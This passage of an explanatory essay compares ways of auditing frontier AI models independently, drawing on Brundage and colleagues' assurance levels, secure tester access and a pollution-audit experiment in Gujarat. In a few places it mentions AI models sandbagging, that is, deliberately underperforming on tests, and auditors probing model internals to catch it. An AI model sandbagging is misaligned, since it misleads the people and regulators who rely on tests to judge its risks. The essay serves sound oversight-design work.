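almost three times as high as before. Each team is as good as it was, but their agreement is worth much less.

The remedy is to choose an outside team that works differently from the developer. A team that copies the developer's methods, uses the same public tests and hires the developer's former staff will tend to repeat the developer's mistakes. Some teams could also study the model's internal workings for signs that it is deliberately underperforming, but that requires much deeper access than an ordinary customer has.

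### Four levels of access

Brundage and colleagues describe how much an auditor could learn at each of their four levels of assurance:

| Level | Access | Duration | What the auditor can be confident about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Questions to several versions of the model, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | No glaring problems, provided the company's statements are true |
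| 2, moderate | A partial view of the model's workings, samples of logs, decision records and staff interviews | Months at least | No obvious negligence or selective reporting in the areas examined |
| 3, high | Full access to all models, training data and decisions | Several years | No major concealment, unless it is very sophisticated |
| 4, very high | Full access, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Continuous | No significant deception, even by a company determined to cheat |

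They roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000–600,000 at Level 1, $1 million or more at Level 2, and several million dollars a year at the top two levels. They attach "very high uncertainty" to these figures.

Level 2 comes closest to an independent estimate. At Level 1, outsiders can run their own tests, but they must trust much of what the company tells them. At Level 2, auditors spend months gathering evidence themselves, remove the safeguards to see what the model can do, and check that the model they tested is the one customers receive. They can also look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. An auditor at Level 3 would learn more, but would supervise the whole company for years, a much bigger job than estimating one model's risk.

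Level 2 still lacks two parts of the cost procedure. Auditors reproduce a sample of the company's own tests to confirm its results, but they do not have to finalize their result before they see the company's. They also do not have to explain in writing why two figures differ. Both requirements would be easy to add and would cost little compared with the audit itself.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that Level 2 auditors have to assume that the areas they sample are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so they could miss a secret training run. They also concede that a Level 1 engagement would not count as an audit by some other fields' standards. They wrote mainly about companies that keep their models' weights private. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.) Models that anyone can download raise problems they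 do not address.

### Letting outsiders in without letting secrets out

Developers worry that outside testers will leak valuable or dangerous information. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examined this risk for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They consulted 39 experts, including some from AI companies, and Google supported the project.

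The paper identifies seven kinds of security risk, including theft of a model, tampering with it, stolen passwords and access that stays open after a test has ended. One example is Meta's LLaMA, which Meta shared with approved researchers in 2023. A complete copy, including the weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Most of the other examples do not involve safety testers. The examples establish that AI companies lose secrets, but not that outside evaluation is a major cause.

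The risk depends on what the testers receive. Hurel and colleagues describe three levels of access: testers can question the model and see its answers, see or adjust some of its inner workings, or have everything, including the weights. Even the first level carries some risk, because a rival can train a copy on the model's answers, as OpenAI suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing. But DeepSeek would have needed only a customer's access, so once a model is on sale, testers at this level add little risk.

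The outside team in the example would not need a copy of the weights. It needs enough computing time to run the model with its own tools, and the model can stay on the developer's machines while it does so. Hurel and colleagues argue for controls that match the type of access instead of blanket restrictions. They recommend, for instance, that testers see only what they need and that their access expires. Companies planning a merger handle a similar problem by letting a few people study confidential papers in a closed room.

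Testing on the developer's machines creates the opposite problem, because the developer may be able to watch the tests and then learn the private questions or work out the result early. Brundage and colleagues want secure systems that keep the developer's secrets from the testers and the testers' questions from the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such software, but only on small models not in commercial use. Until it works for the largest models, the testers will have to rely partly on the developer's promise not to look.

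### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

An outside team may also skew its estimate to please whoever hires it. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Starting in 1996, the state required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported to the regulator. Auditors needed a certificate, which the regulator could withdraw if they filed false reports, and they could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

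These rules did not keep the auditors honest. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, less than it usually cost to take and analyse the samples. Some auditors had evidently not taken all the measurements they reported.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for two years. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. Those whose readings were closest to the colleges'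 earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits wrongly reported a reading as within the legal limit. Audits were even less accurate for particulates, the fine dust from boiler chimneys. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), 59% of plants broke that limit, but ordinary audits caught only 7%. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully when the plant had not chosen or paid them. This suggests that the auditors had lied because of their incentives, not because the state had certified the wrong people.

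The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as 28%. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of severe punishment because the regulator seldom closed a plant or cut off its electricity for a small violation. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The size of the average fall depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the fall was only 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were real.

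Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. The state adopted random assignment and fixed fees for all such audits in 2015, and software now picks the auditor.

### Would it work for AI?

The experiment is strong evidence against letting developers pick and pay their own assessors. It also shows that certificates and rotation may achieve little if the client still pays. The Energy Department had a similar experience with site contractors that employed their own auditors.

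Copying the whole system would be harder. Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. The trial lasted only two years, and they warn that auditors and the colleges checking them might eventually have colluded. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

A 20% recheck is less likely to catch dishonesty when there are few assessments. An auditor in Gujarat who faked ten readings had about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of a college rechecking at least one of them. An AI assessor might complete only a few assessments a year, and if it skewed one, a 20% recheck would usually miss it. A second outside team should therefore probably recheck part of every assessment.

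Paying for accuracy could even do harm. The auditors and the colleges measured the same chimney with the same equipment, so a large difference usually meant the auditor was wrong. But if one AI team gets a model to score 45% and the team rechecking its work gets only 38%, the first team may simply be better at elicitation. A bonus for matching results would punish the most skilled testers and encourage everyone to use the same methods, which would make shared blind spots worse. It would be safer to reduce a team's pay only if the recheck finds a dangerous ability the team should have found.

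Assignments would also have to last longer than in Gujarat, where an audit team needed about a day per visit. An AI assessor may need weeks to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest keeping the same auditor for more than a year when clients are complicated. Drawing a new team every two or three years would preserve most of the benefit, provided the developer can't dismiss it in between.

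A regulator also has to act on honest reports. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, and the plants that cut their pollution were the ones facing that threat. An outside score of 45% will have less effect if a developer can release the model anyway without penalty.

### Who should run it?

A government office that assesses AI models has no clients to please and can use classified knowledge about weapons. The UK AI Security Institute is the most developed example. Hurel and colleagues report that it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. But a government can change such an office's priorities or close it. In 2025 the US government refocused its own centre on national security, including weaknesses in the AI systems of rival countries. The Energy Department disbanded its cost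 analysis office within about five years. A government that wants its national companies to win may also not want to hear bad news about their models.

Accredited private firms could grow faster and pay better salaries. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit and make staff wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. AI testers could hardly meet that standard, because there are so few leading developers. A firm with five equally large clients gets 20% of its fees from each. As long as developers choose the firm that tests them, private testing will look a lot like Gujarat's old system.

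A body funded by a levy on developers could separate the money from the choice. It would collect a fixed charge, draw an assessor from a list of qualified teams, pay the team and arrange the rechecks. The charge could be tiny. On the $100 billion of annualized revenue that Todd counted for OpenAI and Anthropic, a levy of one hundredth of one per cent would raise

0.0001 × $100 billion = $10 million a year,

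or enough for about ten audits at Level 2, if the price of $1 million is right. Brundage and colleagues list a levy among several possible ways to pay for audits, together with payment by insurers or regulators, but recommend none of them because there is so little evidence on how well they work.

A body funded by an industry levy could still fall under the industry's influence. Fixing the levy rate by law would stop companies from threatening to withhold money. Most of the body's board members should come from outside both the AI companies and the testing firms. Even with these safeguards, the body would rely on those firms for technical advice, and its staff might hope to work for a developer later.

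The levy-funded body looks like the best choice, with private teams running most of the tests and government specialists running the classified ones. Its main advantage is that no developer could reward or punish a particular assessor. It would probably need legislation, which is its main drawback.

Any of these arrangements would need more qualified people. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessments of advanced AI. If eight people spent four months on each model, 30 models a year would need

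30 × 8 × 4 ÷ 12 = 80 full-time staff.

That would be a large but feasible share of the existing workforce. Finding specialists would be harder. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few people combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a field such as biology, and many of those people have worked for a developer or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees of AI companies work on narrow technical questions under a lead auditor with no such ties. They also suggest training academic researchers, who already have many of the necessary skills.

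Developers could try the procedure before any law requires it. Three or four of them could pay into a common fund, let someone else select the assessors, and have both the developer's team and the outside team seal their results before comparing them. After a dozen models, they would know how often the outside score was higher, by how much, and whether the difference would have changed a decision.
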